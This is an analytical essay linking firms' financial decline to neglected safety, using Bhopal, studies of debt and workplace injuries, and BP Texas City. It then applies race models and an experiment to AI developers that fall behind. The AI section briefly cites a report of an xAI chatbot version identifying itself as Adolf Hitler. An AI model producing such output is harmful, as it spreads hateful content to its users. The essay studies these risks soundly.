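After a disaster, a firm can lose much more than the damages a court awards, because customers may leave, regulators may become stricter and good employees may go elsewhere. UCC had an unusually large amount to lose, since the Bhopal plant's products brought in only about 0.2% of its sales and a disaster there could damage the rest. A well-informed parent company in that position should have insisted on more protection than a small independent firm would.

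The best reason to doubt explanations based on calculation is that UCC did not do so. Its executives regularly received reports of losses, but they would have had to ask about the flare. Concern for reputation also does little to prevent safety cuts before an accident, because customers can't see which safety equipment is out of use. Reputation matters less, too, to a business about to leave the market.

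Insurers can help if they can check how careful a firm is. Shavell finds that a fully insured firm will take the right amount of care if its premium depends on its precautions. If the insurer can't observe those precautions, insurance may make the firm less careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm. Insurers can verify that a factory has a scrubber more easily than they can judge how well it trains its operators.

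The firms that most need the discipline of insurance have the least reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, the owner has $30,000 in assets. If the owner bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses beyond those assets, which the owner would never have had to bear.

Lenders can write conditions into a loan, but Jensen and Meckling point out that conditions detailed enough to protect the lenders completely would almost require them to run the firm. Lenders also want to protect the value of their loan, not the people living beside the factory. A bank or insurer would have found it difficult to monitor from a distance much of what Bhopal lost, such as experienced operators and routine repairs, though a visiting engineer could have found the gap in the flare pipe in an afternoon.

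A firm can lose money without cutting protection. The clearest example is ICI's fertiliser works in Leith, Edinburgh, which the company wound down without cutting training or maintenance. Macleod recalls "huge financial losses" there as competition from eastern Europe grew. ICI closed the sulphuric acid plant first, then the phosphoric acid plant, then the phosphate fertiliser plants, and shut the whole works in the early 1990s.

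This is one former employee's recollection, and Macleod gives no budgets or accident figures to support it. ICI's head had spoken to the staff about safety only months after Bhopal, when every chemical company was thinking about it. But the account is believable, and the method was sensible because closing one unit at a time reduced the hazard along with the income. UCIL, by contrast, cut staff and repairs while its tanks were still full.

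### Rules that protect safety in failing firms

A regulator can require the repair. Shavell notes that a safety rule works even when the owner has few assets, as long as the owner must comply before operating. In the worked example, an owner with six months left would have to spend the 1 million or close at once, and either would protect the neighbours. But the regulator has to know which precautions matter, and somebody has to enforce the rule. Running the Bhopal plant without a flare reportedly broke existing Indian air pollution rules.

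The law can also make a parent company pay for harm that its subsidiary causes. Shavell expects this to reduce risk if the parent has assets and can control what the subsidiary does. UCC had assets, but it has always disputed that it could control its subsidiary. Criminal penalties can deter managers who have little money to lose, but only if they expect to be convicted. The Bhopal verdict came more than 25 years after the leak.

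Some governments require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance before starting a dangerous activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, warns that such rules can exclude firms that ought to be allowed to operate. In the 1986 paper, Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of harm, but whose expected harm is only about $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude a careful firm that could afford the $100,000. If a firm is already in decline, a minimum asset requirement helps by forcing a decision before the money runs out.

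A decommissioning fund would deal more directly with closure. The owner would pay in early and could spend the money only on controlling the hazard and removing it. At Bhopal, such a fund could have paid for a full crew and a working scrubber until the last of the MIC was gone. But UCIL would have had to pay in before it opened the MIC unit, because the plant was profitable only briefly after that.

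Staffing reviews could stop a company from cutting a crew below what its hazards require. HPOG's *Managing major accident hazard risks* (2019), a guide from an oil and gas industry group, covers how to manage safety during organisational change. One of its case studies examines how organisational change contributed to a 1998 explosion and fire at a detergent chemicals plant in Baltimore, and what managers could have done differently. For a plant like Bhopal, a review would have to base the minimum crew on the amount of MIC in the tanks, because a minimum based on production would have allowed UCIL to make the same cuts.

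US aviation regulators have tried watching struggling airlines more closely. After airlines reported record losses in 2001 and 2002, the DOT Office of Inspector General, which audits the US transport department, noted that the airlines were cutting staff and merging maintenance facilities. It added that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had special procedures for increasing surveillance of airlines in financial distress. According to Fox News' *FAA Challenges Increase With Airline Bankruptcies*, labour unrest and rapid growth also led to closer supervision. Including rapid growth is sensible, since a fast-growing airline can also run short of experienced mechanics.

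Such a procedure may not work. Members of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later doubted the FAA's oversight of distressed airlines enough to ask their staff for a separate report. But the FAA had about 3,300 safety inspectors, although they were also responsible for more than 200,000 private planes, while Madhya Pradesh had two factory inspectors in Bhopal.

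## What studies of firms in financial difficulty find

In theory, debt can make a firm either more or less careful. Economists have tested this with records of injuries, safety violations and accidents, mostly from the United States. They have usually found that firms short of money run somewhat less safe workplaces. But most of the studies count everyday injuries to employees, which are a poor guide to a disaster like the one at Bhopal, which killed people outside the plant but nobody inside it.

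### Debt, cash and injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, linked the injury records of 25,380 American workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 listed companies that owned them. The records came from a government survey and covered 2002 to 2009. In an average year, about 4 workers in 100 had an injury that needed more than first aid.

When a company's leverage, its debt relative to its assets, rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year. That would raise the average from about 4.1 injuries per 100 workers to 4.4. Injuries that kept someone off work rose by 6.5%, and total injuries rose by 7.7% in industries with a lot of physical equipment. These effects are modest, but larger than earlier estimates of how much injuries fall after a safety inspection that ends in a fine.

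The figures come from comparing each workplace with itself in different years, so lasting differences between workplaces can't explain them, though a change of management could. Injuries tracked debt levels from the previous two years but not current or later debt, which makes it unlikely that the injuries were causing the debt.

The evidence on cash is weaker. Companies with more cash and higher cash flow had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Companies that earn more may simply have better managers, who keep both costs and injuries down. The comparison was also a demanding test, because most workplaces appeared in the survey only once and had to be left out, and the rest averaged about three years of records.

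Cohn and Wardlaw then looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. From August 2007 the credit crisis made it hard to replace loans falling due. Between 2002 and 2008 the price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel to more than $130, which gave oil companies more to spend on their other businesses. Cohn and Wardlaw matched each workplace exposed to one of these events with a similar workplace that was not.

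| Event | Change in injuries at exposed workplaces | Same effect scaled to a cash-flow change of 14.6% of assets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | About 2% lower | 8.7% lower | Less certain when the matched workplaces are in the same industry |
| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | About 3% higher | 11.9% higher | The matched workplaces already differed before the crisis |
| Oil prices, 2002–2009 | About 3% lower for each 2.7-fold price rise | 8.4% lower | Only 150 exposed workplaces, in 19 companies |

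The scaled figures assume that injuries change in proportion to cash. In the first two cases, the real change in cash was less than a third of the scaled amount, so the smaller figures are safer to rely on. Still, three unrelated events all showed an effect in the same direction, and the effect was stronger in more indebted companies in the two cases where Cohn and Wardlaw checked. Wardlaw told Insurance Journal (2016) that injuries do cost a company money in the long run, but "on a quarter-to-quarter basis, those debts have to be paid".

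### Why an older study found indebted firms safer

Golbe and Filer used records of 5,492 inspections at 793 plants between 1972 and 1987 to count serious violations of standards set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Firms with higher operating margins, meaning they kept more of their sales revenue after running costs, had fewer violations in every industry Golbe and Filer could test. But firms with more debt also had fewer violations, especially when their margins were low.

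In a simple comparison, companies with more debt had more violations. When Golbe and Filer controlled for lasting differences between plants, more debt went with fewer violations, because the plants most prone to violations tended to belong to indebted companies. Cohn and Wardlaw object that the sample was small and that the controls for these differences were incomplete. But fuller controls would probably have strengthened the link between more debt and fewer violations.

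Both findings can be right, because violations and injuries measure different things. OSHA's safety standards mostly specify equipment and procedures in detail. Lenders also find machinery easier to check than training, and they can accept machinery as collateral. An indebted firm may therefore maintain its machine guards but train its workers less and work them harder, which would reduce its violations but increase its injuries.

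Golbe and Filer's sample also contained few firms in serious trouble. Only about 3% of the inspections were at companies with negative operating margins. Fear of bankruptcy may have given the other companies a reason to take care, but the Bhopal plant had already been losing money for about three years.

### When a firm breaks the terms of a loan

Loan contracts often require a company to keep its net worth, or some other figure in its accounts, above a set level. If the figure falls below that level, the lender can demand early repayment, charge more interest or press the company to cut costs. About 40% of companies with debt break such a term at some point, usually without going bankrupt.

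Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023), in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, studied 2,049 American companies between 2000 and 2017. In the year after a company breached a debt covenant, OSHA violations rose by 22% and total penalties by 83%. Among companies within 20% of the covenant limit on either side, violations rose by 25%. The increase appeared only in companies that had no credit rating or had above-average debt, and did not appear in companies with the highest union membership.

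These violations are enforcement actions, although the paper calls them "accidents". An increase of 22% means only about seven more violations a year for every 100 companies. OSHA often inspects after a complaint, so complaints from workers angry about layoffs could explain part of the rise. However, Chatterjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate survey of injuries at high-hazard workplaces.

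The comparison between companies narrowly in breach of the limit and those narrowly within it is also weaker than an experiment, because the two groups were not very alike to begin with. Those in breach averaged 0.38 violations a year and the others 0.16, but most of that gap disappeared after adjusting for size and other characteristics.

Even so, this study is closer to Bhopal's situation than the studies of ordinary debt. A firm that only owes money has reason to stay out of trouble, but once it breaks the terms of its loan, the lender can insist on cuts. UCC was in a position similar to the lender's when it let the Bhopal plant stay open on condition that UCIL cut costs considerably.

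### Mines in good times and bad

Injuries also tend to rise during economic booms, when firms have more money. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on quarterly records from American metal mines between 1983 and 2015. No single mine can influence the world prices of metals such as gold, copper and uranium, so changes in those prices worked almost like an experiment.

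They estimate that a 10% rise in the price of the metal a mine produces increased injuries per full-time worker by about 1.5% in the next quarter, and safety violations by about 1.3%. New and inexperienced workers explain some of the increase, but injuries also rose among workers who had been at the mine for more than six months. Stopping work for training or repairs costs a mine more in lost output when prices are high.

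To separate this effect from the effect of having more cash, Charles and colleagues looked at companies that owned mines producing different metals. If the price of silver rises, a company that owns a silver mine and a gold mine has more to spend on both, but no new reason to hurry work at the gold mine. They found that a 10% rise in the prices of the metals from a company's other mines reduced injuries at a given mine by about 0.2%. More money made the mines safer, but the effect was only about a seventh as large as the effect of hurrying.

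On these figures, falling demand should on balance make a workplace safer. Demand had also fallen at the Bhopal plant, but UCIL responded to the slack by cutting the people who would have done the repairs. The mining results also concern price changes over a few months, and owners may respond differently to a decline they expect to be permanent.

Healthy companies can also come under pressure. Charles and colleagues cite Caskey and Ozel (2017), who found more injuries at listed companies that barely met investors' profit forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. The companies that barely met the forecasts had presumably hurried production to do so.

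### Private-equity buyouts

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that workplace injuries fell after private-equity buyouts, which are usually financed with a lot of borrowed money. This is evidence against debt being the most important influence on injuries. The study compared 13,452 workplaces belonging to 244 listed companies, bought between 1997 and 2007, with workplaces of similar size in the same industries. Between the four years before a buyout and the four years after it, injuries per employee fell by 11 to 15% relative to the comparison group.

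Inspectors who arrived without notice also found fewer violations after buyouts, so underreporting probably doesn't fully explain the drop in reported injuries. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely. Injuries fell less in buyouts that involved more debt, which agrees with Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier result. However, debt figures were available for only some of the companies.

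The new owners may have chosen companies that were easy to improve. They also took on the debt as part of a plan, whereas a company in decline often borrows to cover its losses. *Dark Side Private Equity*, an article in the University of Chicago Business Law Review, argues that the loan terms in buyouts often restrict spending on training and safety.

Buyouts look much worse in health care. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026) cites studies in which private-equity ownership raised complications among hospital patients by 25% and reduced staff by 11.6%. Patient deaths were 11% higher in private-equity-owned nursing homes. Part of the difference may be due to who suffers the harm. A factory owner pays for injured workers through insurance, lost production and higher wages, but patients bear most of the harm from poor care and can't easily judge the risk beforehand. People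 living near the Bhopal plant were in a similar position.

### Airlines, railways and nuclear plants

Studies of transport are more relevant to disasters, because a crash can kill many people whom the company doesn't employ. According to Golbe and Filer's summary, Nancy Rose (1990) found that less profitable airlines, particularly small ones, had more accidents. But Golbe (1986) found little connection between airlines' profits and their safety. Talley and Bossert (1990) found that profitability affected how much airlines spent on maintenance, but found no clear link between that spending and accidents. The studies may disagree because crashes are so rare that a handful of them can change the results.

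Findings from other industries are also mixed. Golbe (1983) found weaker safety records among American railways in financial difficulty, and Beard (1992) found a link between finances and safety in road haulage. Feinstein (1989) found no evidence that the finances of nuclear plants' owners, measured by bond ratings, affected safety. Those plants belonged to regulated utilities and had government inspectors on site, which may have limited the effect of finances on safety. Cohn and Wardlaw report that Nie and Zhao (2015) found more deaths in China's coal mines at companies with more debt.

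The effects seem to be concentrated in the weakest firms. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite a 1997 study by Dionne and colleagues, which found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. Together with the results on small airlines and on companies that broke their loan terms, this suggests that an average across ordinary listed companies understates the danger at a firm close to failure, although these findings don't show how large that danger is.

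### Whether safer firms last longer

Mark Pagell and colleagues (2020) found that safe workplaces were more likely to close, and closed sooner. Their paper, *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, used records of more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. The finding suggests that competition does not limit the problem by quickly putting careless firms out of business.

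The study measured safety by insurance claims for injuries that kept a worker off the job for at least three days or were likely to cause permanent disability. Organisations with such claims survived up to 56% longer than those without. Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds* adds that the effect was strongest in larger, older organisations. For those with more than 100 employees, the survival advantage lasted until claims reached about $9 million a quarter, a level hardly any employer would see. Those with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing, and high claims were more likely to harm young or fast-growing organisations.

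The 56% figure is weak evidence that neglecting safety helps a firm survive. Pagell and colleagues allowed for industry, growth, staff turnover and output per worker, but they could not tell from their data why organisations with injuries lasted longer. Those organisations may have saved money on precautions, but they may also have been busy, and busy workplaces have more injuries, as the mining study found. An organisation that stays open longer also has more years in which someone can get hurt.

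That finding also seems to conflict with Cohn and Wardlaw's estimate that each additional injury costs a listed company about $99,000. They advise taking that figure "with a grain of salt", partly because badly managed companies tend to have both more injuries and lower value. The two results are compatible if injuries do cost companies money, but seldom enough to close a big one. Rosbach reports in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* that the researchers consider regulation too weak when paying small fines costs less than providing a safe workplace.

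### Why injury records can miss a disaster

Researchers have a practical reason to count injuries, which is that disasters are too rare to study in the same way. Suppose a country has 100 hazardous plants that are losing money, and that each would normally have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster in any year. Over ten years, one would expect one disaster among them. If losing money doubled the risk, one would expect two. But even if it made no difference, the probability of two or more disasters would be

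1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1) ≈ 0.26

Even with perfect records, two disasters in ten years would prove very little. A researcher would need data from many more plants or from several more decades, and the plants would change over those decades.

Injuries are common enough to count, but they are a useful substitute for disasters only if the two have the same causes, and often they don't. The usual workplace injuries are sprains, cuts and bruises, which a company can prevent with better lifting methods, tidier floors and slower forklifts. None of these measures keeps a relief valve or a scrubber working, so a company can reduce everyday injuries while its process safety gets worse.

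On 23 March 2005, flammable liquid and vapour escaped while workers were starting up a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. They came from a disposal drum that vented into the open air instead of to a flare. The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). All of the dead were in or near trailers, which BP had placed as close as 37 metres from the drum.

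Before the explosion, BP had reduced the refinery's injury rate by 70%. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*, BP representative Chappell said the lower rate had led the company to believe that conditions were improving. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. Izundu reported the panel's conclusion that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety.

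OSHA also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on workplaces with many injuries, and made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The refinery had a history of fatal accidents going back to 1985. In a study based on injury rates, Texas City would have appeared to be getting safer.

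BP was also cutting the refinery's budget during this period. It acquired Texas City when it merged with Amoco, another oil company, at the end of the 1990s, and soon afterwards ordered a 25% budget cut, according to CBS News. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that cost-cutting by Amoco and then BP "left the Texas City refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe". BP's executives made major cuts without assessing the effect on safety, according to Process Engineering's *Cost cutting BP bosses blamed for Texas City disaster* (2007). The board also found that executives knew of safety problems at the refinery before the explosion, according to the chronology in Merritt's *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*.

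BP replied that its own investigation had not identified past budget decisions as a critical factor or an immediate cause. That defence is narrow, because a budget set years earlier is almost never the immediate cause of an explosion but can determine how much equipment a site replaces and how many people it trains. The Chemical Safety Board's finding also has a weakness, because the Board did not compare the refinery with others that made similar cuts and had no explosion.

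BP was one of the world's largest and most profitable companies at the time, so profitable companies can also neglect process safety. As at Bhopal, the owner could afford better protection but demanded savings without making sure the cuts spared the equipment and staff needed to prevent a disaster.

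## Whether AI developers that are behind face the same pressure

An AI developer that trails its rivals can still have plenty of money, and even the leading developer can lose money every year. A comparison with Bhopal therefore has to distinguish four conditions that are easily confused: making losses, falling behind rivals, running short of capital, and planning to leave the business.

| Condition | The Bhopal plant in 1984 | A developer that is behind in a growing market | What it tempts managers to do |
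|---|---|---|---|
| Making losses | Yes | Often, but the leader may be too | Cut spending that brings in no income |
| Falling behind rivals | It had lost customers to cheaper products, but its owners had given up on winning them back | Yes | Hurry |
| Running short of capital | No, its owners had ample money | Only if investors lose confidence | Put off work that investors can't see |
| Planning to leave | Yes | No | Let staff go and leave repairs undone |

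Losses at Bhopal were a sign of decline, but an AI developer may lose money because it is spending heavily on its next model. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Such a company could save far more money by training fewer models than by dismissing its safety researchers. Training fewer models would also reduce the hazard, whereas stopping production at Bhopal left the hazard in the tanks.

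A shortage of capital is more worrying. A developer that has to raise money within months will favour work that impresses investors, such as building a more capable model. Investors can't easily judge how well a company tests its models, much as Golbe and Filer thought outsiders would struggle to judge a factory's safety spending.

### What safety costs an AI developer

Safety work takes staff, computing power and time, and it can reduce an AI developer's sales. Researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities could instead be making it more capable. The chips they use could instead be used to train the next model or answer customers' questions. The developer earns nothing from a finished model while people test it. And a developer that withholds a feature, or trains its model to refuse certain requests, may lose customers to a rival with fewer limits.

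AI developers can use the same chips for safety work, research or serving customers, whereas the Bhopal plant could not have used its idle scrubber to make Sevin. Gan quotes Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as calling its computing power "a single, fungible pool" and saying that demand has historically exceeded supply. A company in that position has less computing power left for research or customers when it gives more to safety.

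In Gan's illustrative scenario, a developer puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The speed of capability research depends on the square root of the computing power it gets. If the developer doubles safety research to 10% and takes the extra from capability research, its speed changes by a factor of

√(45 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.95

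Doubling safety research would slow progress from any given point by about 5%. The scenario covers the 18 months from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. On Gan's formulas, the doubling would lengthen that period by about 18 days. Taking the extra computing power from customers instead would cause no delay, but customers would get 11% less of it.

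On these assumed numbers, cutting safety research would save a developer only 18 days, too little for a company six months behind to catch up. Holding back a finished model for two months of testing would delay it much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. A developer in a hurry therefore has most to gain from shortening tests and loosening limits, even if it has enough cash.

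### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied the effect of hurry by itself. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and money plays no part. The race has four steps:

1. Each team has a capability, *x*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum.
2. Each team chooses a level of precaution, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
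3. Each team's score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

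Suppose each team knows only its own capability. A team that takes slightly less precaution is more likely to win, but a win is then more likely to end in disaster. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has more to lose from the added danger. With *n* teams, the two effects balance at

s = x ÷ (en − e + 1)

or at full precaution if the result is above 1. With two teams this becomes *s* = *x* ÷ (1 + *e*), so the less capable team takes less care.

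If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has to consider only the team just behind it. Call the gap between them Δ. To draw level, the follower would have to reduce its precaution to *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's, and its AI would then succeed with that probability. By staying behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can take precautions up to the point where the follower gains nothing by overtaking:

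s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ ÷ e

In one example, two teams can each have a capability between 0 and 1, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. The stronger team has a capability of 0.9, and the weaker team has either 0.3 or 0.8.

| What the teams know | Weaker team's capability | Stronger team's precaution | Weaker team's precaution | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own capability | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 55% |
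| Only their own capability | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 55% |
| Both capabilities | 0.3 | 0.60 | Would need 0 to draw level | 40% |
| Both capabilities | 0.8 | 0.10 | Would need 0 to draw level | 90% |

When capabilities are secret, the weaker team takes the least care, but its carelessness never causes the disaster because the stronger team still wins. The weaker team adds to the danger by frightening the leader into taking less care, which happens only if the leader knows how close the weaker team is. When both teams' capabilities are known, narrowing the gap between them from 0.6 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 90%.

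Less enmity makes the race safer. When *e* falls to 0.5, the stronger team's precaution rises from 0.45 to 0.60 if capabilities are secret. If capabilities are known, the stronger team takes full precaution with the wide gap but only 0.20 with the narrow one. More rivals can make the race more dangerous. Among five teams with secret capabilities and maximum enmity, a team with a capability of 0.9 would choose a precaution of 0.18.

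The results depend on the assumptions that one team wins everything, that only the winner's AI can do harm, and that any added precaution slows a team down. These assumptions fit AI companies only loosely. AI companies sell competing products side by side, and a company in third place can do harm with a model it has already released. The results give better reason to fear that a close rival will make the leader careless than that the laggard itself will cause the accident.

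### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a model in which the laggard can win. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and each can use it now or wait to understand it better. A state that uses the most advanced version it can build is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

As a simplified case, suppose a developer that is behind can make one attempt and will certainly lose if it waits. The attempt has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, a 39% chance of winning and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. The developer's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster and −*e* if it loses.

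Cost of waiting: e

Expected cost of the attempt: 0.11 + 0.5e

The laggard does better to make the attempt if *e*, its loss from defeat, is above 0.22. It would therefore make the attempt if *e* were 0.6, because the expected loss from trying is only 0.41, but would wait if *e* were 0.2.

The full model gives a similar result. The laggard gambles if it has a lot to lose from defeat and a reasonable chance of winning with inferior technology. If it is far behind, it waits. *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that the shared risk will fall if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete using a version it understands better. Under these conditions, a laggard is most dangerous when it is close enough to win but can do so only by taking a risk.

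Stafford and colleagues were writing about military rivals. A company that comes third in a growing market can still make a good profit, so it loses less by falling behind than a military rival does and has less reason to take risks. The pressure is greater on a company whose investors backed it expecting it to win. Limited liability adds to the pressure, since a company close to failure has little left to lose in a disaster.

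### What newer models add

In most newer models, the developer that is behind races, and the models differ mainly on whether the leader races too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies developing AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is high enough, the leader can do best by pausing until safety knowledge catches up, while the follower keeps going at full speed. The follower's speed does no harm until it catches up with the leader, because the paper treats only the most advanced AI as dangerous.

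Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar split between states, in which a leader well ahead pauses and the laggard sees a chance to overtake. When the two are nearly level, both tend to race. If both consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to race, because a competitor that holds back suffers just as much if its rival causes the disaster. The two models differ in whether a competitor's own restraint can make it safer.

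The effect of the gap also depends on whether competitors know its size. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. AI companies often publish test scores that show how close they are, but they may keep their best models private. Fudenberg and Koh find that such secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

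Most of these models leave out shortage of money, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer, because its companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each company more resources always speeds up the race. With few companies, it can also make the outcome safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Above a certain number of companies, it makes the outcome less safe. UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, adds that companies may keep racing even when they expect it to leave them worse off, because a rival's disaster would harm them anyway. Whether a shortage of capital makes a company that is behind more dangerous may therefore depend on how many companies are competing.

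Speed could also matter much more than how much computing power goes to safety. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three similar developers racing at full speed have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each has to put a quarter of its computing power into safety, the chance falls to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research reduces it to 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison is more informative than the exact figures. Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, since its rivals slow down only partly.

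### An experiment with people who fell behind

Only one of these studies tested how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, a player could choose Safe and advance one step, or choose Unsafe, advance one and a half steps and earn more. Games lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who had advanced furthest won a prize. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything they had earned.

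Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the title claims more than the data can support. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without the players' first moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a larger lead increased the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe.

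Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis. They had expected players' choices to depend on the level of risk and on how willing each player was to take risks, but the data supported neither prediction. The most reliable predictor was the opponent's last move. People were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and that applies to players who are ahead as well as those who are behind. The players also risked only their own earnings, while a careless AI company can harm people who have no part in the race.

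### Reasons to doubt that laggards are the main danger

The harm a model can do depends on its abilities, whatever its developer's rank. If a leading developer's model needs strong safeguards this year, an equally capable model from a developer that is a year behind will need them next year, unless other people have strengthened their defences in the meantime. Similarly, the methyl isocyanate at Bhopal was just as dangerous even though the plant was a tiny part of Union Carbide's business. Carelessness may do less harm at a company that is years behind, because its models are weaker.

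*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that careless companies will not necessarily prove incompetent and fail before they can build anything dangerous, because cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, after managers had played down faults in a flight control system. Both companies are still very large. The page also cites a July 2025 headline reporting that the AI company xAI had won a US Defense Department contract while a version of its chatbot was still identifying itself as Adolf Hitler.

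These examples show that careless companies can survive, but not that they usually do. Volkswagen and Boeing were also large, established manufacturers, which could pay penalties that might have put a smaller rival out of business. Still, the study of Oregon employers found that organisations with injury claims tended to last longer than those without. A team can also be very good at making a model more capable while neglecting to test it.

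The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hopeful about markets. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety helped cause both failures. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and they leave open how much its approach will hurt the company.

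Four companies are a small sample, and regulators caused some of the effects attributed to the market. Cruise, for example, fell behind partly because regulators took away its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that companies in many industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. They also offer social media as a counterexample. People can usually tell when a car has caused a crash, but harm from a recommendation algorithm is much harder to prove, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on such algorithms.

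Customers are most likely to reward safety they can notice. A business will drop a chatbot that insults its clients or leaks their data, but it has much less reason to pay for research into a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest in preventing many types of accident, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophes. Factories show the same division between everyday injuries and process safety. A developer that is behind could therefore have a polite, reliable product and still be badly prepared for a disaster.

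If the leading developers publish their safety tests and training techniques, a laggard may also be able to copy them and save the cost of inventing its own. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that leading companies work together on safety research so that competition doesn't drive standards down. Copying would mainly reduce what the laggard spends on researchers. It would still need computing power to test each new model, and it would still have to delay the release or withhold features if the tests went badly.

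Sharing safety methods could encourage recklessness. Stafford and colleagues show that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can persuade competitors to use a version they would otherwise have avoided, which in some cases raises the overall risk. It therefore makes sense to share methods that reduce danger substantially, and to check what companies do with them. But if a competitor that is behind is going to release its model anyway, this effect is a poor reason for the leader to withhold an effective safeguard.

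The leader may be just as tempted to cut corners, so a close race is probably a better warning sign than last place. The leader has the most customers, revenue and reputation to protect, which should make it careful about accidents, but it also has the most to lose from being overtaken. In the example from *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader gives up nearly all precaution when it sees a rival close behind. The study of American metal mines found that prosperity can be dangerous too, because stopping work costs more when prices are high. AI developers in a growing market face a similar cost whenever they pause, whether they are ahead or behind.

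### Who guards the models when a developer fails

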